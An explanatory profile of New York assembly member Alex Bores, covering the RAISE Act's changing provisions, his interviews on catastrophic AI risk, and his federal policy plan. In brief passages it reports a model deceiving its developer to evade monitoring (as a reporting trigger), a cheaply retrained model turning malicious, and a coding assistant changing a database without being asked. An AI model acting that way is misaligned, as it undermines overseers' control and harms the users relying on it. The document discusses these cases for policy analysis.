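# Alex Bores on AI risk and regulation: his interviews, articles and talks

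## Who is Alex Bores, and when and where has he spoken about AI?

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, and represents part of Manhattan's East Side. He co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models, which lawmakers identify by the computing power or money used to train them. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from AI executives and investors, announced that he would be its first target. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Bores lost the primary on June 23, 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI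 money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

### From labour relations to the Assembly

Bores traces his politics to second grade, when Disney locked out his father, who worked on the broadcasts of *Monday Night Football*, and Bores stood outside a Disney store with a protest sign. He told the story on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (April 2026). He later studied industrial and labor relations at Cornell, where he joined a student campaign to hold Nike responsible for severance owed to 1,800 workers in Honduras. He came away believing that many countries with terrible working conditions had good laws, and that the problem was enforcement.

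After working at a firm that prepared economic evidence for trials, he spent 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells heavily to governments. He started as a data scientist and rose to lead a large part of its civilian government business, with clients such as the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He says he left because of Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He then joined a couple of startups. During his years in the industry, he also earned a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning.

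That background is real but easy to overstate. Bores told Klein that Palantir was "aggressively anti-AI" when he worked there because its leaders thought the value lay in organizing messy data. His direct experience with AI came at a startup that used early transformers, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (November 2025), he said the startup's products "were not that great" and the company went under. He knows how such systems work and how technology companies behave, but he has not built a frontier model and does not claim to have.

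Bores won a contested primary for an open Assembly seat in 2022. He describes himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree to hold office at any level in New York. In City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations*, he recalled that voters usually responded "So what?" during the campaign, before ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. In May 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, he guessed that a poll of his constituents would not put AI near the top of their worries, although people who learned of his background often told him they were terrified.

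By early 2025, Bores counted about eight AI bills among his priorities. He classifies AI bills by whether their outlook is optimistic or pessimistic, whether they address near-term or long-term concerns, and whether they cover one use of AI or AI in general. He considers most state bills pessimistic and near-term. His own bills included one on disclosing training data and another on protecting people's likenesses. He placed two at the long-term end, the RAISE Act and a bill that would have made developers strictly liable for whatever went wrong.

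### The RAISE Act and its versions

The Act mainly requires developers of frontier models to write a safety plan setting out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do with the results. They must publish the plan, with redactions, and tell the state when something goes seriously wrong. State officials do not test the models or license them. If a developer breaks the rules, the attorney general can sue for civil fines.

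In a memo that accompanied the bill in March 2025, Bores listed four things AI labs need to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), which quotes the memo, adds a fifth requirement, not deploying unsafe models, which was in the bill but not on his list.

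Two of the five are in the final law. The first column below shows the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as Bores introduced it, and the last shows its replacement, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | Bill of March 5, 2025 | Bill that passed on June 12, 2025 | Law after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
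| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus smaller models distilled from these | The same, but distilled models only above $5 million | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with no cost test |
| Developers covered | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same, counting only final training runs | Full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue, lighter ones below |
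| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, for developers above the revenue line |
| Yearly third-party audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine (first, then later violations) | 5%, then 15% of training compute costs | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
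| Start | 90th day after becoming law | 90th day after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

("Distilling" a model means training a smaller one on the outputs of a larger one so that it ends up with similar abilities.)

The legislature cut the audits and the whistleblower clause first, before the bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul. Both were still in the New York State Senate's print of June 3, 2025, but neither is in the New York State Assembly's print of June 9, which matches the version that passed three days later. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) connects the loss of the audits with worries about their cost and effectiveness. Bores explained the loss of the whistleblower clause by saying that New York labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. That qualification matters because the deleted clause had expressly protected contractors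 and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, as well as ordinary staff.

The fines had also changed by June 3, from a percentage of training costs to a flat sum. The two formulas give the same maximum at $200 million of spending, for both first and repeat violations, so the switch lowered the maximum fine for any company that had spent more than that on training frontier models.

The ban on unsafe release lasted longer. It barred large developers from putting a frontier model into use, or offering it to others, if doing so carried an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a crime that an AI commits with little human involvement. Nothing in the wording made the developer's own tests decisive, so a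 court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the model had passed them. The ban was therefore broader than people often describe it, as a ban on releasing a model that fails its developer's tests.

This clause was still in the bill when Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. It was later removed by a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill after its sponsors agree to pass negotiated changes in the next session. Eight days before the signing, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she wanted to rewrite the bill along the lines of SB 53, California's new AI transparency law. According to MultiState, she had reportedly threatened a veto if she could not replace the whole text. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier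 AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

Bores introduced the agreed amendment on January 6, 2026. It cleared the second chamber on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the June text and replaced it with one based largely on California's law. The law that takes effect in January 2027 therefore has the same name and purpose as the one Hochul signed in December 2025, but little of its wording.

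The final text keeps a weaker form of the release ban. A large developer must comply with its own published plan, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. A company breaks the law if its plan says it will not release a model above some danger threshold and it then releases one, but the company chooses whether to include that commitment. The final text also weakens the requirement for outside checks. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but no longer has to hire an auditor. A later bill, which the New York State Senate has published, would bring back a yearly outside check on whether developers follow their plans.

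Bores and his Senate partner, Andrew Gounardes, presented the final law as stronger than California's. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they pointed to a new state AI office funded by developers' fees, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California. These are real advantages, but the release didn't mention the loss of the ban, and the deadline now applies to fewer events. The June bill required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) whenever the theft was evidence of increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. In one case, developers must still file a report even if no one has been hurt. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring,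 outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

When Bores sums up the Act in four provisions, the date matters because the four are not always the same. In March and May 2025 he included whistleblower protection, which was then in the bill. By April 2026, talking to Klein, he had replaced it with the release ban, less than a month after Hochul signed the amendment removing that ban. Both provisions were in the bill at some stage, but neither is in the law that takes effect in 2027.

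### A guide to his statements

Bores was working on AI regulation before he gave his best-known interviews. He told Tech Brew that he wrote a first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024, sent it to all the major AI developers and got their edits back, then did the same with a second draft that December. The bill trackers Plural Policy and PolicyRisk record the same dates for the later steps he listed, amendments in May and June 2025. If the August date is right, he was drafting before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the frontier-safety bill that inspired his own, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. It is unclear whether he also spoke publicly about catastrophic risk in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. His account of that year dates from November 2025, when he was already running for Congress on the issue.

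From March 2025 the record is much fuller. His main statements, with the audience for each, are these:

- March 2025, City & State. This is a trade publication on New York government, which officials, their staff and lobbyists read. Bores ran through his whole set of AI bills and gave the RAISE Act a few sentences.
- May 2025, The Cognitive Revolution. Nathan Labenz's podcast is for people who build AI or follow it closely. Labenz liked the bill but spent most of an hour and three quarters probing its definitions, which makes this the best source for why Bores drafted it as he did.
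- October 2025, For Humanity. The podcast deals with the danger of human extinction from AI, so Bores was talking to listeners who were already worried. The bill was waiting for Hochul's decision.
- November 2025, Tech Brew. He spoke to this technology newsletter for business readers just before Leading the Future named him as its target.
- December 2025, Odd Lots. Bloomberg's podcast on markets and economics has an audience of investors and others who follow finance.
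- April 2026, The Ezra Klein Show. This was probably his largest general audience, and a mostly liberal one. The 93-minute conversation came out two months before the primary, and much of it concerns jobs, the industry's political spending and what government could do with AI.
- June 2026, The Nation. Its readers are on the political left, and this was the month of the primary.
- September 2026, Fortune. He reached business readers here in the same month that he launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that helps Democratic-aligned groups agree on an AI agenda.
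- October 2026, WNYC. New York's public radio station brought him back to a local audience, four months after his defeat.

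## What does he say about catastrophic risk, and what should AI companies have to do?

Bores sorts worries about AI by the same three either-or questions he uses for AI bills. He classes the RAISE Act as pessimistic, long-term and about AI in general. He told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025 that he had chosen that category because few other legislators were working on it, and that other concerns mattered too. He described himself as bullish about AI in the short term and wary in the long term.

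He uses "near-term" for harms that have already arrived, such as discrimination and lost privacy, and "long-term" more loosely for dangers that may only be starting to appear. Within a month he was treating some of these long-term dangers as urgent. In the June 5 episode of the Firewall podcast, *Tame the Beast Now* (2025), he argued that problems from job loss to bioweapons were imminent. The day before, NY State of Politics reported on a column in which he and Gounardes quoted an AI developer's warning that it could be too late if regulation did not arrive by 2026.

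### Misuse and loss of control

Most of the risks he described in 2025 involved people misusing AI. In March he told City & State that AI was like a ball of uranium, which can go into a bomb or power thousands of homes, and that basic safety standards help people get the benefits and avoid the dangers. In December he made the same point about biology in Odd Lots' *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop* (2025), saying that abilities that help cure diseases could also help make bioweapons. He admitted that the uranium analogy was imperfect. Uranium does nothing by itself, so the comparison leaves out an AI that pursues aims nobody gave it. American reactors also need a federal licence and regular federal inspection, far more than the RAISE Act ever required of AI developers.

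Besides weapons of mass destruction, the bill covered crimes that an AI commits largely by itself. Labenz called these "automated crime", a phrase Bores said he would adopt. Bores said a developer would be responsible only for help that made a material difference. That would not include a model giving the same rough outline of a nuclear bomb as a Google search, or a determined person manipulating a model into breaking some obscure law. Developers also had to plan for theft by "sophisticated actors", meaning foreign states, because he thought ordinary corporate security was probably too weak for such models.

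Bores told Labenz that the bill did not require developers to consider cyberattacks, since the risk was already there and "maybe that ship has sailed". He was only partly right, because the bill covers crimes that an AI commits with little human involvement, and these would include a cyberattack that it carried out largely by itself. By July he and Gounardes were putting "devastating cyberattacks" first in their list of dangers.

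That list comes from a joint statement of July 31, 2025, which Gounardes published as *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking the warnings seriously. "Sam Altman is right," the two legislators replied, adding that he and other AI leaders were making the case for the RAISE Act. Altman's remark is good evidence that a leading developer took the danger seriously, but he was not endorsing their bill. The background to the statement also cited the International AI Safety Report on the possibility of society losing control over AI, a danger that Bores had discussed much less.

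Bores discussed catastrophic AI risk in an October 2025 episode of For Humanity, whose audience is mainly concerned with that subject. The episode notes call AI an existential risk and mention researchers' estimates of up to a 10% chance of extinction, but they do not present that figure as Bores's own forecast.

He was more explicit in April 2026, when he told The Ezra Klein Show that he saw no reason why superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, would not arrive. He said that if he had a magic wand, he would slow development until there was much more progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He also said that directing AI towards good ends does not solve that problem, because a system might go off in a completely different direction while pursuing them. In October 2026, he was still trying to "sound the alarm", as WNYC put it, about AI's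 rapid advance on the station's *Agita over the AI apocalypse*.

By 2026 he was speaking openly about loss of control, but the law he had written dealt with it only marginally. Its wording may still remain fairly useful as AI changes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the boundary between misuse and an AI's own misaligned actions "will blur as AI gains more agency", according to SiliconANGLE. The bill's crime category depended on how little a human did, so a prosecutor would not have had to establish whether the aim was the user's or the AI's.

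### A floor under competition

Bores gave Klein the fullest version of his argument for legislating, which starts with the companies' own warnings. He said many AI executives had signed a letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and perhaps promoted a pause. He was confusing two documents. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The call for a pause came from a Future of Life Institute letter two months earlier, which those three did not sign. The mistake does little to weaken his argument, which relies on the Center for AI Safety's statement.

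Companies then made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, which Bores understood as a first step towards binding federal rules, but no such rules followed. Meanwhile, companies were telling him that they could accept certain safety standards but would have to cut corners if their competitors did. He concluded that the law should set a minimum standard that every company must meet. He had told City & State that most of the big developers were already close to meeting it.

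In May 2025 he illustrated the temptation with a company that is two months behind in the race to build human-level AI and decides to skip a test. He blamed the pressure of quarterly profits, because he expected the bill to apply almost exclusively to public companies, with "some extremely well funded exceptions". OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, would have been among those exceptions. By December, on Odd Lots, he was also blaming the rush for funding, which affects private companies too.

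OpenAI's safety framework is written evidence of the competitive pressure Bores describes. It allows the company to make adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI had paused its reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) that August, so a company can sometimes hold back by itself. But the OpenAI clause also exposes a weakness in Bores's solution. A company that writes its own safety plan can include an exception for competition, and could then loosen its safeguards when a rival does while still following the plan.

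Bores acknowledged this feature of the bill, telling Labenz, "We are largely letting the companies grade their own homework." He argued that the companies would set the standard in advance, when they were not under real economic pressure, and that two checks would remain. An outside auditor would assess whether they had followed their plan and best practice, and the bill would forbid releases that carried an unreasonable risk. A plan that amounted to "we don't care about safety" would fail the second check. Neither check is in the law that takes effect in 2027, so his description fits that law better than the bill he was defending.

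Bores's comparison with tobacco and oil is about what companies do with their own findings. Cigarette makers knew that their products caused cancer and denied it, and oil companies did the same with climate change. Bores argued that an AI developer should not release a model if its own tests show a massive risk. When Labenz took the comparison to be about addictive products, Bores corrected him and said that he used AI every day.

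The tobacco history supports a duty to act on internal research, but AI companies differ from tobacco companies in that their leaders have advertised the danger, as Bores's Altman example shows. The more likely failure is that a company in a hurry does not look very hard for risks. A rule that depends on a developer's own test results could reward it for running weaker tests. The bill addressed this by requiring developers to explain why their tests could support their conclusions, and an auditor would have checked their work. Bores used the tobacco comparison again with Klein in April 2026, and acknowledged that the release ban and the audits were both gone.

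By August 2025 he had new evidence that companies could follow such rules, because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to the European Union's code of practice for AI. In a statement that Gounardes published as *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), the two sponsors said this made clear that claims that safeguards were impossible had always been "a lie". The signatures do suggest that safety plans and incident reports are practicable, but they are weaker evidence that companies are willing to accept them. Meta had refused to sign, and although signing was optional, the code lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not.

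### Who the bill would have covered

Bores explained in May 2025 that the bill applied to a company once it had spent a total of $100 million training frontier models. The company could reach that total with one $100 million model, twenty models distilled from frontier models at $5 million each, or any other combination.

During this explanation Bores repeatedly said "parameters" where the bill counts operations. Parameters are the numbers stored in a model, and operations are the calculations a computer performs to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 10²⁶ parameters would be a hundred trillion times larger.

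The distillation rule was largely a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models startled the industry in early 2025. Bores accepted that the bill would miss DeepSeek's first famous model, because he believed it had been distilled from an OpenAI model below the 10²⁶ threshold. He wanted the rule to catch the next one, but by his own arithmetic it probably wouldn't have. Labenz recalled that DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $6 million. At that price, a company would have to distil seventeen models before it passed $100 million, so a newcomer with one powerful distilled model would remain outside the law. The rule was better suited to catching a rich company that produced many distilled models.

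Bores estimated that the bill would apply to fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. He deliberately set the threshold high after critics of earlier legislation complained that it would cover startups, and he exempted academic research because academics have less incentive to skip safety steps. Labenz gave an example of a dangerous change to a model that cost too little for any plausible spending threshold to cover. Researchers he had worked with spent about $25 to retrain an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and its responses became malicious in general, even including fantasies about AIs enslaving humans.

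### Open models, reasonable risk and small fines

Cheap retraining also makes open release difficult to regulate. A developer that releases a model openly publishes its weights, which anyone can then download and alter. Labenz pointed out that a rule treating open and closed models alike would still burden open ones more. Meta could train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it could not stop someone else from removing the refusals.

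Bores replied that companies always ask for regulation based on risk, and that it would be bizarre to consider every part of the context except open release. He asked whether there was any capability that people should not give to the public, such as detailed help with a powerful bioweapon. Anyone who says yes accepts that there is a limit, and the bill left each developer to decide where it was. His answer is strong on the principle, but he was less convincing when he predicted that the bill would not change behaviour, on the grounds that no company's leaders want to cause 100 deaths. If that were enough, there would be little need for the law. Labenz expected that Meta might soon have to hold back a model because it had no way to make open release safe, and Bores's reasoning implies that in that case it should.

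New York's law is harder to enforce against foreign developers. Bores told Odd Lots that a company such as DeepSeek could ignore the law but would risk a court order removing it from American app stores. Such an order would hurt a company that wanted American customers, but it would not affect copies of the model's weights that people had already downloaded.

Labenz also asked how a developer could know whether a risk was "unreasonable" when even specialists are unsure that their tests reveal everything a model can do. Bores replied that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, which he called a "totally unsatisfying answer". He added that detailed instructions would soon go out of date, and that he was getting about as many requests for more detail as for less. His appeal to reasonableness is sound, since courts have long applied that standard to new activities. But the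 balance of requests doesn't show that the rule is clear.

Labenz illustrated the difficulty with a pandemic that kills 10 million people and a model that adds a one in 100,000 chance of causing it. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which is the bill's threshold. Bores never said whether a chance that small would be unreasonable. He had a better answer when Labenz observed that about 100 people die on American roads every day. The bill counted only deaths from weapons of mass destruction or automated crime, so it excluded ordinary accidents.

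He was also more precise about incident reports. One trigger for a report was a model acting without a user's request. Labenz said this already happened all the time, and gave the example of a friend whose coding assistant had recently altered a database the friend never meant to change. Bores answered that developers needed to report an incident only if it increased the risk of critical harm. An employee forgetting to log out would not qualify, but China stealing a model would.

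Labenz noted that the maximum fine of $30 million was about what technology companies had paid to settle lawsuits with Donald Trump. He suggested a softer version of the bill that would require a safety plan but do less to police what was reasonable. Bores said the bill was already the compromise, because he had accepted perhaps 95% of the public criticism of the previous year's legislation even before the labs sent him their edits. He also said a plan needed minimum standards, or a company could submit a single sentence announcing that it was building human-level AI. The final law sets requirements for the plan but is otherwise close to what Labenz proposed.

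On the size of the fines, Bores replied that companies would make decisions about mass death for reasons other than the fines. That may be true, but his argument rests on the idea that competition can overwhelm good intentions, and a small fine does little to offset that pressure. In December 2025 he told Odd Lots that even $10 million for a first violation might be too low. The final law's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is 0.6% of the yearly revenue at which a developer takes on the law's full duties. His separate bill on strict liability would have dealt with the incentive more directly, because a company would have paid more for greater damage.

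### Auditors and whistleblowers

Labenz had seen auditors in financial services become too close to their clients, and he worried about the same thing in AI. He said the organisations that test frontier models depend on developers for access and are very careful about what they say in public. Bores compared his proposed audits to SOC 2, a system in which outside consultants assess a company's security. Every developer covered by the bill already demanded SOC 2 reports from its suppliers, so the process would be familiar.

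The comparison with SOC 2 shows that audits are workable, but not that auditors would be independent, because a company chooses and pays its SOC 2 auditor too. A customer who distrusts a SOC 2 report can take its business elsewhere, whereas the people at risk from a catastrophe have no such choice. Bores conceded that capture was "certainly a real risk" and said he would watch for it rather than legislate in advance.

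He also called audits "really core to the bill", about a month before the New York legislature removed them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits will be a practical test of Labenz's worry about capture.

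Bores considered whistleblower protection just as important, and described it as the one part of the bill that everyone agreed on. He told Labenz that existing law protects workers who report illegal conduct, but that a company might create a catastrophic risk without breaking any law. His bill would have protected people who reported such risks, and it covered the outside auditor as well as the developer's workers. A company that retaliated would have had to pay up to $10,000 for each employee and each act of retaliation. A court could also have ordered it to restore the person's job and responsibilities.

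Bores thought the $10,000 was too low, and said it was nothing compared with these companies' resources. It was the standard figure across New York law, and a recent attempt to raise it in cases involving child workers had failed. Labenz doubted that a court order could do much for an employee whose colleagues no longer trusted them and quietly shut them out of important work. Bores, who comes from the labour movement, answered that courts have long experience of reinstating workers fired for organising. He admitted he couldn't promise the system would work as it should.

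His account of the gap was too simple, because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers who disclose what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law is being broken. This supports his later explanation that existing law covered most of what the deleted clause did. But an engineer who fears what a model might do in a year could struggle to show that the danger is specific, and the clause on catastrophic risk would have helped most in that situation.

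### Models that companies use themselves

Bores told Labenz that "deploying" a model, under the bill, included using it inside the company, with exceptions for testing, development, evaluation and compliance with the law. Labenz had assumed that the bill applied only to models available to the public. Bores thought that more of the risk was now coming from internal use, partly because companies might decide not to release their most dangerous models.

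Labenz had said this could matter because developers increasingly hope to have AI do their AI research, and the models they use for it may be more capable than anything on sale and have fewer safeguards. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing a problem, so he expected that whistleblowers would be most likely to come forward over this kind of use. Bores's definition was ahead of much of the debate in May 2025, but its exceptions left it unclear whether the rules on deployment apply when a company sets a model to work on building its successor. The company could argue that this is development.

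## Why does he say states should act, and what would he have Congress do?

Bores would have preferred that Congress write these rules. He explained why most fully in November 2025, when Tech Brew asked him whether a patchwork of state AI laws was a real problem. He said it was, because for many parts of AI policy "the best solution would be a federal bill". But he argued that Congress is slow, and that states can try out policies, drop the ones that fail and leave Congress to adopt the best. By his count, Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774. He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

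Those totals are good evidence that New York legislates faster, but not that it legislates better. The RAISE Act's history only partly supports him. Legislators replaced its text nine months after passing it, before any developer had to comply, which is the kind of quick correction he was describing. But a company preparing for the June 2025 version was preparing for rules that never took effect.

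### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. The proposal would have preempted state laws, meaning that federal law would override them, without replacing them. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, called it a "regulatory vacuum" and argued that AI changes too fast for anyone to declare it safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade.

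The Senate rejected a pause on state laws by 99 votes to 1 that July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Republicans tried again through a defence bill in December and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. It called for suing states with "onerous and excessive" AI laws, denying them grants, and drafting a light national standard for Congress to pass, according to Governing's *States Plan to Continue Regulating AI, Despite Trump's Order* (2025). Bores responded that "Big Tech billionaires are the ones who are really in charge".

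He was more measured in an NPR interview three days later, which KAXE's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025) carries in full. He said the RAISE Act could not be onerous, because it largely held companies to promises they had already made. He also argued that nobody could have thought such laws a burden, because nobody had sued over them. This argument is weak, because Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act and California's law did not take effect until January 2026, so developers had little reason to sue.

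He was more persuasive on preemption itself. He agreed that fifty state standards with no federal one could, in theory, hold back development, and said Congress could solve this by passing a national standard. He said it should not fail to pass a law and then stop anyone else from acting. In April 2026 he told The Ezra Klein Show that Trump's order had targeted the RAISE Act. But the RAISE Act was not yet law when Trump signed the order, which singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

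The Consumer Federation of America (2026) complained that a White House framework published on March 20, 2026 again sought to keep states from regulating AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill was a harder case for Bores because it offered something in return. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that it would also adopt transparency rules similar to those of California and New York.

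That is close to the bargain he described on NPR. But two months earlier he had told Klein he was embarrassed that the RAISE Act was the country's strongest AI safety law. A three-year freeze at about that level would also have halted the state experiments he values.

### Would fifty states write fifty rulebooks?

One early advert against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bores had answered this objection on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025, saying that no state had yet passed a law like the RAISE Act and that sponsors in about six states were coordinating their bills. He had also avoided conflicting rules before, when he copied California's law exactly to stop employers from claiming inventions that workers made in their own time. The technology industry supported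 his law even though it limited what companies could do.

Since then California, New York and Illinois have all passed fairly similar laws on frontier models. California requires large developers to publish safety plans, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's final text follows most of California's approach but shortens the deadline to 72 hours and leaves whistleblower protection to existing labour law. Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and its main addition is a yearly independent audit from 2028.

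A developer could probably satisfy all three states with one safety plan, a 72-hour reporting routine and one auditor. It would still need lawyers to compare definitions, since an incident that counts in one state may not count in another. So Bores's reply holds up well for frontier safety. Even in Republican-led Utah, a bill by state representative Doug Fiefia mostly mirrored California's law, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. OpenAI has come close to agreeing with Bores. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls states "valuable laboratories" whose ideas now form "an emerging consensus on frontier safety", and proposes building a national framework on them.

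However, the laws match partly because Hochul's rewrite removed New York's ban on unsafe release, which Bores had wanted to keep. On NPR he had contrasted California's "transparency standard" with New York's "real safety standard", and the ban was the main difference between them. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that he attributed her changes to the industry's influence. If the ban had stayed, developers would have faced quite different laws in the two largest technology states.

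The objection is also stronger when applied to AI law as a whole. Governing counted 159 AI laws that 46 states passed in 2025, on subjects from chatbots to political adverts, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating more six months after the order. Coordination among a few sponsors of frontier bills does not address this wider set of laws.

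Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, raised a different problem in *Governing*. Companies cannot train a separate model for each state, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates the whole country. Making state laws similar doesn't solve this, because people would still be governed by laws from states where they have no vote. Bores's only real solution is the federal law he says he wants.

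### The plan for Congress

Bores published his plan for a series of federal laws in February 2026. He told Klein that it contained 43 ideas. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* reported his view that most Americans want guardrails but do not know which policies would provide them. *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress*, a blog post from the same month, lists the main proposals under eight headings.

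For frontier models, he would make the RAISE Act national and add independent safety testing, which the New York law does not require. Developers would have to report cybersecurity incidents and disclose key facts to regulators. He would also limit the government's use of foreign AI tools and have officials prepare for catastrophes.

That work needs people who understand the technology, so the plan would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, and hire more experts. Klein asked how a government with fixed pay scales could compete with the salaries AI companies offer. Bores said it should pay more, and pointed out that states already do so for football coaches. He also wants a federal version of Empire AI, a cluster of AI chips that New York bought for its public universities, so that researchers can work on alignment and other problems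 at lower cost.

He justified this by saying that AI was the first major technology to develop with basically no government involvement beyond some research grants. This understates the government's role, since the US Navy paid for one of the first neural networks in the 1950s. But he is right that private companies build today's frontier models and that the government depends on them for much of what it knows about AI.

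He told Klein that the United States should negotiate with other countries, including China, and build systems to verify what each side is doing. Some checks would track where AI chips are and how people use them, and others would examine the models. This is his answer to the argument in Trump's order that America must avoid cumbersome rules because it is racing its adversaries. His plan also includes export controls, which could make China less willing to cooperate, though they might give American negotiators something to trade.

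Bores's plan, which puts children first, would require age checks for riskier AI services, let parents see how their children use them, and make chatbots scan for signs of self-harm. He would ban AI-generated sexual abuse material. As a state legislator, he proposed legal protection for developers who test whether their models will produce it, because the test can be a crime. He told Klein that he did not want to keep children away from AI, and that a personal AI tutor could help them if teachers and parents could see the conversations. Schools would have to change too, perhaps by having pupils write essays by hand or in software that records their typing.

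Klein suggested that protecting children was a good place for Congress to start, because there was enough agreement to pass something and learn from it. Bores agreed. Even Trump's order suggested leaving state child-safety laws alone. But a service cannot check children's ages without checking everyone's, which means collecting more personal data, while Bores wants stronger privacy protections. He proposes a national privacy law, a ban on selling personal data, and disclosure of when people are dealing with an AI and what data developers trained it on.

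To address deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), the plan combines penalties with technical standards for tracing a file's origin. Bores has promoted C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a record of origin to a file, and told Tech Brew that a solution was closer than most people thought. Such records can help someone prove that a photograph is genuine, but they are less useful against a forger, who can remove the record or use software that never adds one.

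He wants Congress to handle all this in separate bills. He told Tech Brew that a single AI bill would be like "one economy bill", and made the same case to Zeballos-Roig (2025), in *AI is coming for jobs*. Separate bills would keep a dispute over frontier models from blocking protections for children. But they would require Congress to pass many AI laws, and his argument for state action depends on Congress passing very few laws of any kind. As Axios noted, Congress has failed for more than a decade to pass a national privacy law.

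### Data centres and the electric grid

Bores sees data centres as a possible way to pay for a better electric grid. He told Klein that the money for upgrades normally comes from taxpayers or from customers' bills, "again, you and I". AI companies have enormous amounts of capital and are desperate to build quickly, so he would let them build faster in return for funding the upgrades.

A new data centre must wait in a queue to connect to the grid. Under his proposal, a developer could move to the front, ahead of its competitors, if it used a very high share of renewable energy and paid both the full cost of its connection and an additional fee to strengthen the grid elsewhere. The plan would also protect residents from rate increases, monitor water use and close property-tax loopholes.

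Klein was sceptical because he had heard promises of a modern grid in 2009 and again under President Biden. Bores said Klein's cynicism was warranted, but that private money was available this time. That helps only where money is the obstacle, since a fee alone does not produce a permit or settle a dispute over a power line's route. The incentive would also weaken as more companies accepted it, because they cannot all go first. The fee would then work more like an ordinary connection charge, which could still raise useful sums.

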